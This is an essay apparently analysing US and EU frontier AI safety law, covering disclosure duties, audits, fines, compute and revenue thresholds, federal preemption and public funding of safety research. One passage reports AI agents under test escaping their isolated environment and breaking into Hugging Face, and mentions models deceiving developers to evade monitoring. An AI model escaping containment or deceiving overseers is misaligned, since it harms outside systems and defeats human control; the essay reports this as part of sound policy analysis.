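| Maximum fine | 1 million dollars per violation | 1 million for the first violation, 3 million for later ones | 1 million for the first violation, 3 million for later ones |

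Under New York State Senate's *§ 1428. Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. This registration duty resembles a license, but a company meets it by filing and paying, whatever its model can do. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) lists the penalty for not filing as 1,000 dollars a day, plus the unpaid share.

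Lawyers disagree about how burdensome it is to have separate AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call the laws part of an emerging patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard, because they are substantially alike and developers operate in those states and nationwide. The second description seems more accurate for frontier developers. Latham & Watkins put no dollar figure on compliance, but expect that for more than a year, companies ready for the California and New York laws will need no significant new spending to comply with Illinois's. If that is right, the laws add little to developers' costs and therefore do little to equalize costs between them.

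### Tests and audits

Testing costs more than disclosure because it takes evaluators, computing power and often time before launch. SB 53 requires a company to summarize the assessments its own framework calls for, so a company that plans few tests has few to report. Legislators in California and New York considered requiring outside evaluation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that New York dropped the idea after fierce opposition. California's legislators added such a requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote.

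From 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, give that auditor access to unredacted documents and publish a summary of the findings within 30 days of receiving them. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law, which largely means whether it followed its own framework. A company with a weak plan could follow it exactly and receive a clean report. The audit does stop companies from gaining an advantage by publishing a strict plan and then quietly ignoring it. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify as auditors at first, because financial auditors tend to lack expertise in AI safety and AI safety researchers tend to lack formal audit experience. California is also preparing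 for more auditing. Newsom has signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice describes how developers can comply. According to CSIS, the EU rules cover more models than any American state law and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights, though the Act doesn't require outside evaluators. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, these duties began in August 2025 and the European Commission's power to fine developers for breaking them began a year later.

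Anthropic wants American law to go beyond disclosure. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes a system modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Every model above a certain training compute would undergo testing by a qualified third party for four dangers:

- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of human control
- automated AI research that could make the other three worse

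The tester could be a government agency or a private organization that the government authorizes and inspects. Developers would also have to meet strong security standards for their model weights and report incidents promptly.

Amodei says Anthropic supported transparency laws first because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the risks would take, and a law written then might have imposed pointless work while missing the real dangers. He thinks there is now evidence of those risks, particularly because Anthropic's Mythos Preview model can find weaknesses in software.

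How much a mandatory safety test evens out competition between developers depends on whether a model has to pass it before launch. Suppose developer A spends two months making its model safe, while developer B skips this work and submits its model immediately. If B has to pass, failing forces it to do the two months of work and lose its head start. If the law only requires B to take the test and publish the result, B can launch two months ahead of A with a bad report.

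### The power to stop a release

Amodei's proposal would therefore let the government block a model or reverse its release if outside testing shows an unacceptable risk. If a regulator holds a rushed model until it is safe, rushing no longer earns the 3 million dollars a month shown in the payoff table, even without a fine.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, already lets the Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. American legislators have been more reluctant. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS, whose analysis runs to June 2026, concluded that the shutdown requirement had lost support and found it in none of the newer state bills it studied.

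On November 18, 2026, Gavin Newsom announced recommendations for new AI legislation, summarized in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would let the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI. The shutdown power would involve several layers of intervention instead of a single switch, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). Most incident reports would be due within 48 hours instead of 15 days. California's legislature has not yet passed any of these recommendations.

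The federal government has already forced one company to withdraw models, though it used a law written for a different purpose. It became more interested in reviewing models after April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. In June, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI that set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to models before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a Lawfare analysis from October 2026, reports that this access can begin up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

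On June 12, the government issued an export control directive that barred people who are not US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's two most advanced models. The directive forced Anthropic to withdraw both models, which returned on July 1. Lawfare's analysis adds that OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

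For 19 days Anthropic could not offer its best products while its rivals' models stayed on sale, so nearly all of the cost was a competitive penalty. The size of that penalty depends on how many customers moved to a rival and stayed there. Some may instead have waited or used Anthropic's older models, which would have cost the company little. There seem to be no public figures that separate these groups, so nobody outside the companies can say how large the lasting loss was.

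If the government had instead set a standard for hacking ability and applied it to every model, any rival with an equally capable model would have had to withdraw it too. The episode may also have made companies warier of being open, since Anthropic had released Mythos cautiously and still received the order two months later. Amodei would limit the blocking power he proposes to the four named dangers and add protections against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. Those limits matter for even competition as well as for fairness, because a regulator who can choose which company to stop can create a larger competitive penalty than the one the law was meant to remove.

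### Required safeguards

Disclosure and testing requirements don't specify what a developer must do about a danger it finds. Safeguards add running costs and reduce capability for as long as the model is on sale. SB 53 requires a company to describe in its framework how it applies protections, but sets no minimum level of protection. The legislature declared in the opening findings that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the operative sections create no general duty of care.

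A legislature that wants to equalize these costs can prescribe either the safeguard or the result. If it orders every company to screen requests with a second model, their costs will be similar, but the order may soon be out of date. If it requires that models resist a certain kind of attack, each company can choose its own method. Costs will then differ, but no company can save money by leaving its model vulnerable. The EU's requirement that developers reduce systemic risks is closer to the second approach, although developers and regulators can disagree about what words such as "reduce" require.

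Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators are considering a duty of care for AI companies. Such a duty generally requires reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and courts often look at common industry practice to decide what is reasonable. That would put pressure on a company that does much less than its rivals, but it would do less to raise the standard if all the companies were careless. The cost would also be hard to predict until judges had decided some cases.

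### Federal proposals and the state laws

The Trump administration has opposed state regulation of AI for most of its term. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws and dropped it. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress replace those laws with a light national framework. CSIS argues that the states have been useful test beds, because their strictest bills failed and the moderate ones that passed could be a model for Congress.

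Current federal measures are mainly voluntary. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026, which includes safety audits, is also voluntary. These arrangements can equalize the burden of safety work among companies that take part and keep their word. They don't constrain companies that stay out, and a participant that finds the tests too slow can leave.

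Several proposals would create binding federal rules. They differ most sharply over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

| Proposal | Main content | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, June 2026 | A federal AI framework | Overrides them for three years |
| OpenAI's proposal, June 2026 | Puts the main duties of the three state laws into federal law | Overrides them |
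| Senate draft, September 2026 | Duty of care; power to block unsafe models | Overrides them |
| FRONTIER Act, House bill 9925, updated November 2026 | Oversight of frontier AI, including catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself | Sets a federal minimum |

The first draft came from a Republican and a Democrat, and one safety group objected that it did too little about advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses OpenAI's plan, which the company calls "reverse federalism". In July, Restrepo (2026) wrote in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that the House bill could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that Trahan's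 updated version adds the federal minimum. By late November Congress had enacted none of these proposals.

A single federal law can put a careful company at a greater disadvantage if it replaces stricter state laws. Suppose state laws make company B spend $5 million on safety work it would otherwise skip, while company A spends $20 million by choice. A's competitive penalty is $15 million. If Congress overrides the states and requires only $1 million of work, the same rule still binds both companies, but A's penalty grows to $19 million. A federal minimum avoids this problem because states can keep stricter rules. Since the leading developers operate nationwide, a stricter rule in California would probably affect all of them.

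OpenAI's plan would keep developers' duties roughly as they are and make it harder for states to tighten them. This would have little effect on competition at first, but it would matter more later, because California could no longer adopt standards like those Newsom has recommended unless Congress agreed.

### Fines and the gain from launching early

A purely profit-driven company obeys a rule only if the expected fine exceeds the gain from breaking it.

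A company with revenue of $500 million a year, the point at which the state laws' fines start to apply, takes in about $42 million a month. If it launched a model one month early by skipping tests it had promised in its framework, and the early launch added a tenth to that month's revenue, it would gain $4.2 million. Suppose the authorities have a 50 percent chance of discovering the breach. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year would gain $167 million from the same decision.

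The EU row uses the AI Act's maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models. Article 101, as adopted in 2024, sets it at 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The example assumes one euro equals one dollar.

| Maximum fine, with a 50 percent chance of detection | Expected fine for the smaller company | Expected fine for the larger company |
|---|---|---|
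| California, one violation | 0.5 million | 0.5 million |
| All three states, first violation in each | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |
| All three states, repeat violation | 3.5 million | 3.5 million |
| EU | 7.5 million | 300 million |
| Gain from launching a month early | 4.2 million | 167 million |

The state fines don't deter either company, even when all three states impose the maximum for a repeat violation. With one California violation, the smaller company profits from skipping the tests whenever the extra month adds more than 1.2 percent to its monthly revenue. Under these assumptions, the EU's fine deters both companies because it grows with the company, and it would deter them at any chance of detection above 28 percent. But this fine is a maximum that regulators may never impose, and it applies to breaches of European duties, which won't always match the promises in an American framework.

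Better detection helps only a little in the states. Illinois's audits might make discovery almost certain from 2028, and California and Illinois legally protect employees who report violations. But even if detection were certain, the three states' fines for a repeat violation would total 7 million dollars, which is enough to deter the smaller company but only about 4 percent of the larger one's gain.

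California could seek a separate penalty for each violation, up to $3 million in total if the company skipped the tests, published a misleading report and failed to report an incident. But the state would have to prove 334 violations to outweigh the larger company's gain at a 50 percent chance of detection. Companies also worry about their reputations and about losing staff and customers. These concerns may well deter them more than the fines do, but a law that depends on them protects least against a rival with little reputation to lose.

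California's most prominent action against a frontier developer so far relies on broader laws. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over an incident in July, when AI agents the company was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part over two and a half days. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during tests in more than 80 incidents, but it had publicly disclosed only 27.

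The reported claims are unfair competition and public nuisance. It is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the break-in. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to produce such deception.

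The unfair competition law carries a civil penalty of just 2,500 dollars per violation for each of the two OpenAI entities that Bonta is suing. If a court counted each of the 53 or so undisclosed incidents as one violation by both entities, the total would be about 265,000 dollars. The state is also asking the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations, which could cost far more. Giving up profits has the advantage of rising with the gain, but it isn't enough by itself to deter a company that expects to escape detection half the time, since such a company keeps half its gains on average.

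OpenAI replied that California's suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If only OpenAI has to pay for better containment, the suit will put it at a disadvantage against companies with similar failures. But if those companies expect to be sued next and tighten their own tests, their costs will rise too.

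## Compute and revenue thresholds that decide who is bound

Only a few companies can train a model dangerous enough to justify these duties, so each law needs a test that excludes everyone else. Ideally, a company could apply the test before training begins, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. Legislators have mostly chosen training compute, which a developer must budget for in advance. LawAI, a legal research group, calls compute thresholds an excellent first filter but would combine them with exemptions, tiered duties and tests of what models can do.

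The threshold also determines which rivals must meet the same safety requirements. A company above it still faces a competitive penalty relative to any capable rival below it.

### The current thresholds

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it as equivalent, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds $10^{25}$ FLOP. Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that a developer may contest the presumption by showing, from the model's actual capabilities, that it poses no systemic risk.

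The three American states set the threshold ten times higher. California's SB 53 (reproduced by AGORA), New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (which amended the RAISE Act) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* all define a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes operations the developer later uses for fine-tuning (further training on narrower material), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material changes.

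The states then add a revenue test. A developer has the full set of duties only if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A developer that exceeds only the compute threshold must still publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses, report critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't need a safety framework or, in Illinois, an audit.

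| Law or bill | Test for the model | Test for the company | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumption above $10^{25}$ FLOP | None | In force |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Above $10^{26}$ | Revenue above 500 million dollars for full duties | In force in California; the others start in 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act as signed in 2025 | Above $10^{26}$ and 100 million dollars of compute, or a distilled model above 5 million | Over 100 million dollars of compute spent on frontier models | Replaced in 2026 |
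| Michigan HB 4668 | Over 5 million dollars of compute | Over 100 million dollars of compute in 12 months | Bill |
| California SB 1047 | Above $10^{26}$ and 100 million dollars, with a lower line for fine-tuned models | None | Vetoed in 2024 |

New York replaced its spending test with a revenue test in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the change narrowed the group of companies with full duties. The state also dropped the clause on distilled models that JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety* describes.

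The EU has kept its compute threshold despite pressure to change it. In 2025, France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies (Bertuzzi (2025), *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. By April 2026, tens of models looked likely to pass the threshold within months, but the Commission had not committed to an update (Bertuzzi (2026), *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The consolidated text of July 27, 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, still sets the threshold at $10^{25}$.

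California's Department of Technology must send the legislature any recommended changes to the state's definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that.

### Estimating training compute

A common rule of thumb gives a model's training compute as

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights) and $D$ is the number of tokens, the word fragments on which it trains. For each token, a model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

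Meta trained two versions of its Llama 3.1 model, with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens each. The smaller one comes out below the EU's line and the larger one above it:

$$6 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) \approx 6.3 \times 10^{24}$$

$$6 \times (405 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.6 \times 10^{25}$$

Neither reaches the American line. With the same number of tokens, a model would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to do so.

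The formula works for a single, simple training run, but real development is more complicated. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether the total should include the computing power used to generate artificial training data, repeat part of a run that failed, or try a technique that didn't work. Suppose a developer uses $9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP for training and another $2 \times 10^{25}$ to generate the data. The model exceeds the American threshold only if data generation counts. The definition in the state laws doesn't mention data generation, and states with identical wording could interpret it differently.

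### How many companies the laws reach

CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above $10^{26}$ FLOP: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About 15 more were between $10^{25}$ and $10^{26}$. By this count, the EU's strictest tier includes about 18 models, while the American laws impose their full duties on two companies.

Two is almost certainly too low. Epoch AI can list a model only if it has some basis for estimating the training compute, which developers rarely publish, and several companies have released more capable models since May. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* predicts that the law will apply to a handful of companies and names Anthropic and Meta as well as OpenAI. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies are building frontier systems. Illinois should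 soon provide a better count, because its law requires the state to publish a list of the large developers that register from 2027.

If the real number is five to ten, the state laws bind most of the American companies that compete at the frontier. The laws mostly do not bind those companies' customers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company is not a frontier developer if it only uses, hosts or builds applications on someone else's model.

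### What a compute threshold misses

Distillation is the most obvious gap. A company could train a model with 30 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens written by a stronger model. By the formula, this would take $9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the American threshold, however capable the resulting model. New York's original clause would have covered some distilled models. CSIS suggests that legislators dropped it because it would have missed small, powerful models produced by other techniques.

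Training compute also leaves out the computing power a model uses while answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason before it answers, and the model does better on many tasks when it has more time to think. A smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed the same month o1 was released.

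This gap exists even inside companies the laws bind. SB 53's safety frameworks and model reports apply only to a large developer's frontier models. If the company also sells a small model that is nearly as capable, the law doesn't require a risk summary for it.

The state laws count a developer's own fine-tuning toward its compute total, so a company can't avoid the threshold by splitting one large training run into stages. But to be a frontier developer under California's law, a company must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. A company that trains away the safeguards of someone else's frontier model with relatively little compute therefore seems to have no duties under the law. SB 1047 would have covered some of these companies, because it applied to fine-tuning that used at least $10^{25}$ FLOP and cost at least 10 million dollars.

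Over time, a fixed threshold can also become too high for efficient developers and too low for ordinary ones. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) argues that new designs let developers train sophisticated models with less compute, which makes compute a less and less reliable measure of what a model can do. If efficiency doubled every year, an ability that takes $10^{26}$ FLOP today would take only $1.25 \times 10^{25}$ in three years, well below the American threshold. Meanwhile, chips get cheaper. If $10^{26}$ FLOP costs 100 million dollars now and the price halves twice, a company could cross the threshold for 25 million, perhaps with a model far behind the frontier.

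The revenue test misses companies funded by investors rather than sales. A startup that has raised 3 billion dollars, has no product and trains a model above $10^{26}$ FLOP would have only the lighter duties, although it may be competing as hard as any other developer. The test also responds late to growth, because the laws use revenue from the previous calendar year. A developer whose revenue jumps from 100 million dollars in 2027 to 2 billion in 2028 doesn't have the full duties until January 2029. A subsidiary of a large company gets no such relief, because its affiliates' revenue counts.

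### Companies, capabilities or spending as the test

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the company, rather than the model, the main target of regulation. The law would cover a developer once its yearly spending on AI research or computing power passed a certain amount. Its duties would apply to its activities as a whole, including how it protects valuable research secrets and whether an insider could sabotage its safety systems. The United States already regulates banks and insurers this way, partly because their products change too quickly for rules about each one to keep up.

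The proposal addresses only who is covered, and is compatible with light or heavy duties. It handles o1-mini well because a large developer's small models come under the same rules as its big ones. It also removes most of the reason to keep a training run just under a compute limit. The revenue tests in the state laws are partly based on the same idea, but a company's revenue matters under those laws only if it has a model above $10^{26}$ FLOP.

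The weakness of a spending threshold for levelling competition is that it may not cover a company that spends little because it distills a competitor's model. Such a company is the rival most likely to undercut a careful developer. Regulators also have to define which spending counts, since a cloud company buys chips for its customers as well as for its own research.

Testing a model's capabilities directly would come closest to measuring its danger. The EU partly allows this, because the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold. California's legislators considered a weaker provision for SB 53 that would have let the attorney general propose rules for dangerous smaller developers, but they dropped it. Governor Newsom had already warned, when he vetoed SB 1047, that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the ones that bill covered.

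A capability test is hard to use as the only trigger. Researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that such properties will probably emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. Every developer, including the small companies the law was meant to exempt, would also have to run the tests to find out whether the law applied to it.

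Michigan's bill sets spending thresholds for both the model ($5 million) and the company ($100 million over a year). The first would cover a model with a cheap final training run, while the second would exempt hobbyists and small startups. CSIS thinks the bill's drafters had in mind DeepSeek's R1, which reportedly cost only $6 million to train, though earlier experiments seem to have cost much more.

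| Trigger | Main strength | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A developer can estimate it before training | Small but capable models |
| Revenue | Spares companies that can't easily pay | Investor-funded companies |
| Yearly spending | Covers all of a big developer's models | Rivals that copy cheaply |
| Capability tests | Closest to the actual danger | Uncertain until training is well under way |

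Yearly spending looks like a better test than revenue for deciding which companies to bind if the goal is to remove the competitive penalty, because a company can compete using investors' money long before it has customers. New York's original law also tested spending, but it counted a developer's total, not yearly, spending on training frontier models. The state dropped that test to match California.

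### Where a weak rule can reduce safety

A law also has to decide whether to bind the companies that build general models, the specialists that adapt them for users such as hospitals or law firms, or both. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this choice as a game. A general developer first decides how much to invest in performance and safety. A specialist then builds on the result and sells the product, and the two share the revenue. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both.

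A simplified version with only safety shows how a rule can backfire. Suppose each point of safety in the final product earns each company 1 million dollars. Contributing $x$ points costs a company $x^2/10$ million dollars, so each further point costs more than the last. Without regulation, each company contributes 5 points, because a sixth would cost more than it earns.

| Rule | General developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Profits in millions (general developer, specialist) |
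|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5, 7.5 |
| Final product must reach 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8.0, 1.6 |
| General developer must reach 1, final product 8 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 7.9, 3.1 |
| General developer must reach 6 | 6 | 5 | 11 | 7.4, 8.5 |
| General developer must reach 10, final product 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10.0, 10.0 |

In the second row, the general developer knows that the specialist has to reach 8 points to sell anything, so it contributes nothing and leaves the specialist to provide all 8. Compared with having no rule, the general developer earns more and the product is less safe.

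Laufer and colleagues find that this happens only when the minimum is no higher than the safety the market would have produced anyway. It can happen when the rule binds the specialist alone or both companies, but never when it binds only the general developer, who then has nobody to leave the work to. They prove that every game of this type has some backfiring rule if costs are quadratic, as in the example, and the two companies would invest in both safety and performance without a law.

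In the last row, a strong rule on both companies doubles safety and raises both profits, because each can invest knowing that the other can't take advantage of it. The rule works as a commitment device, as the fine did in the payoff table for developers A and B.

The American state laws avoid this trap because they put duties on general developers and not on specialists. Laws about particular uses of AI are more exposed to it. The game has only one general developer, though, so it can't show what happens when several compete. The researchers also don't consider that a specialist could make a model less safe, though they acknowledge that fine-tuning can do this.

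### Whether the rules protect established companies

Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape rules to serve their own interests. For instance, established companies might support a law that costs every company 5 million dollars a year because they can afford it and newcomers can't.

| Yearly revenue | Compliance cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| 50 million dollars | 10% |
| 500 million dollars | 1% |
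| 20 billion dollars | 0.025% |

The law binds all three companies equally, but complying takes a share of the smallest company's revenue 400 times as large as the share it takes of the biggest one's. The smallest might have to leave the market or sell itself to a rival. No company can undercut the others by skipping the required work, but the rule still changes which companies can afford to compete.

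The Free State Foundation (2026) argues that a patchwork of state laws falls hardest on startups, and that a company could in theory face 51 different laws on the same activity. It favors a light federal framework instead. Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) counts more than 1,500 AI bills in state legislatures this year, so the worry about volume is understandable. A Cato Institute paper argues that regulation also discourages people from trying to build some products, a loss that no company's accounts show. It cites objections to Colorado's AI law from dozens of small businesses and startups in the state.

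These criticisms apply much better to broad AI laws than to the frontier laws. California's legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and its thresholds spare those companies. A company with 50 million dollars of revenue that builds on an existing model has no compliance costs under SB 53. A company of that size that trains its own model above $10^{26}$ FLOP publishes a short report and has little else to do unless something goes wrong. These laws therefore don't impose the 10 percent cost shown in the table.

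The history of the thresholds also fits poorly with a plan to keep out cheap competitors. Such a plan would favor low thresholds and a clause on distilled models, but New York removed that clause and kept its high threshold. Anthropic's own proposal for a transparency law covered only the largest developers.

Established companies can also capture regulation more subtly, by keeping the rules close to what they already do. CSIS notes that largely the same companies, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, gave their views on all the frameworks it compared. The state laws overlap with existing industry practice, which is some evidence of influence, though legislators might also copy that practice because they know companies can manage it. Either way, the more likely result is a weak rule, which leaves careful developers with most of their competitive penalty.

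The charge would be stronger if the duties were heavier. Suppose a law required outside testing and approval at a cost of 50 million dollars a year. A company with 20 billion dollars of revenue would pay 0.25 percent of it, and a company that had just passed 500 million would pay 10 percent. Stokel-Walker's suspicion of the big American companies' motives deserves more weight for such proposals than for the disclosure laws those companies have supported so far.

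### Companies just below the line

A threshold gives companies near it a reason to stay below it, which is easiest when the threshold is set in compute. A developer planning a run of $1.01 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP could use 2 percent less training data, finish at $9.9 \times 10^{25}$ and avoid the frontier duties for that model, with only a tiny loss of ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect regulators to respond by auditing how companies train, which would cost both sides money without making anything safer.

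Staying below the revenue line costs more. Take a company with revenue of 495 million dollars that keeps a fifth of each extra dollar as profit. If full compliance costs 5 million a year, growing to 510 million would add 3 million in profit but 5 million in compliance costs. Growth would leave the company better off only if revenue passed 520 million. A company growing at the pace of the leading AI developers would pass through that range in weeks, so the incentive to stay below the line is probably a minor problem.

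The larger problem is that the threshold exempts some rivals. Under the law that costs 50 million dollars a year, a developer with 600 million dollars of revenue would be at no disadvantage to the industry's giants, because they would have to do the same work. But it would be at a disadvantage of the full 50 million to an equally capable startup with 450 million dollars of revenue, which would be exempt. The exemption thus protects newcomers from a barrier to entry but creates a competitive penalty for companies just above the threshold.

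Legislators can make crossing a threshold less abrupt by phasing duties in. Illinois gives a company at least 90 days after it first becomes a large developer before it needs an audit. A law could also make some costs rise with revenue. New York and Illinois already divide their regulators' running costs among large developers "pro rata", and if that means in proportion to revenue, a company just above the revenue threshold will pay little.

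Safety work itself is harder to scale down, because a model that can help build a biological weapon is just as dangerous when it comes from a small company, and running only a fifth of a test may reveal nothing. A government could instead require the full test from every developer with a sufficiently capable model and pay for it for small developers. That would remove the barrier to entry and the gap in coverage, at taxpayers' expense.

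## Public and joint funding of safety research

If a government pays once for a good safety test and the research behind it, every developer can use both. Economists call such knowledge a public good because one company's use of a published method doesn't leave less of it for others, and nobody can easily keep them from using it. A company that finds and publishes a method therefore bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with its rivals.

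Suppose a new way to detect deception in AI models would cost $30 million to develop and be worth $10 million to each of five developers. The research is worth doing, since together they would gain $50 million. But a developer that paid for it alone would lose $20 million, so none would. Even if it cost only $8 million, each developer would prefer to wait for another to pay. A developer could keep its discovery secret to protect its investment, but its rivals would then have to go without the method or pay to discover it again.

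### Research costs and running costs

Suppose the method also costs $5 million a year to run. Developers A and B use it, and C doesn't. The table shows each company's first-year costs in millions of dollars.

| Who pays for the research | A's cost | B's cost | C's cost | A's penalty against B | A's penalty against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 35 | 5 | 0 | 30 | 35 |
| A and B equally | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
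| The public | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Public funding covers the developers' one-off cost of $30 million, but A still spends $5 million a year that C doesn't. Over five years, A's total cost falls from $55 million to $25 million. If A's business grew tenfold and its running cost grew with it, A would spend $50 million a year, and the one-off saving would matter much less.

A funder that wants to reduce the competitive penalty should therefore fund research into making safeguards cheaper to run. If a second project halved the running cost, A's penalty against C would fall to $2.5 million a year, even if C never used the method.

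Whether C is a foreign company or the developer of an open-weight model, it can use a published method without paying for the research. Research funding is also less prone to leakage than a domestic rule, because it doesn't raise A's costs and so gives customers no reason to switch to C. But it doesn't oblige C to adopt the method and pay its running cost. Cheaper safety can also encourage developers to race faster, which in Gan's model cancels about a quarter to a third of the benefit.

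### From a call for proposals to a result

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, leads an international fund, the Alignment Project. The fund opened its first call for proposals on July 30, 2025. According to *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the institute, applicants had six weeks to describe their problem, plan and budget in a short expression of interest. The institute judged these on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team.

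Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to improve their proposals with a research sponsor from the institute. A separate panel, which excluded the sponsors, assessed the final versions, and each of the fund's backers could also apply its own criteria. Winning teams sign a funding agreement and receive their money monthly in arrears, after reporting on agreed milestones. They submit a final report when the project ends.

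According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a project should normally last four to six months. The grant covers all eligible costs, including salaries and access to computing power, but not lobbying or long-lasting equipment. Researchers own what they invent, and the Alignment Project gets a free worldwide license that it can pass on to others. Papers, code and prototypes count as results. A team could therefore meet its obligations with a prototype and no paper, and other developers might then need a license from the team or the project to use the work.

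The first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, as it reported in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. One grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, for a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Another grant went to economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. The £27 million in funding averages about £450,000 per project.

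In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second funding round that summer. The project's page, *The Alignment Project*, now says a similar program is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A university would struggle to build a permanent research group on half-year projects when the next round is uncertain.

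### How much money there is

Britain also funds safety research through its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a program that develops ways for AI agents to write software along with a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification. The program's current call focuses on cybersecurity, so only part of the budget addresses whether AI models themselves behave safely.

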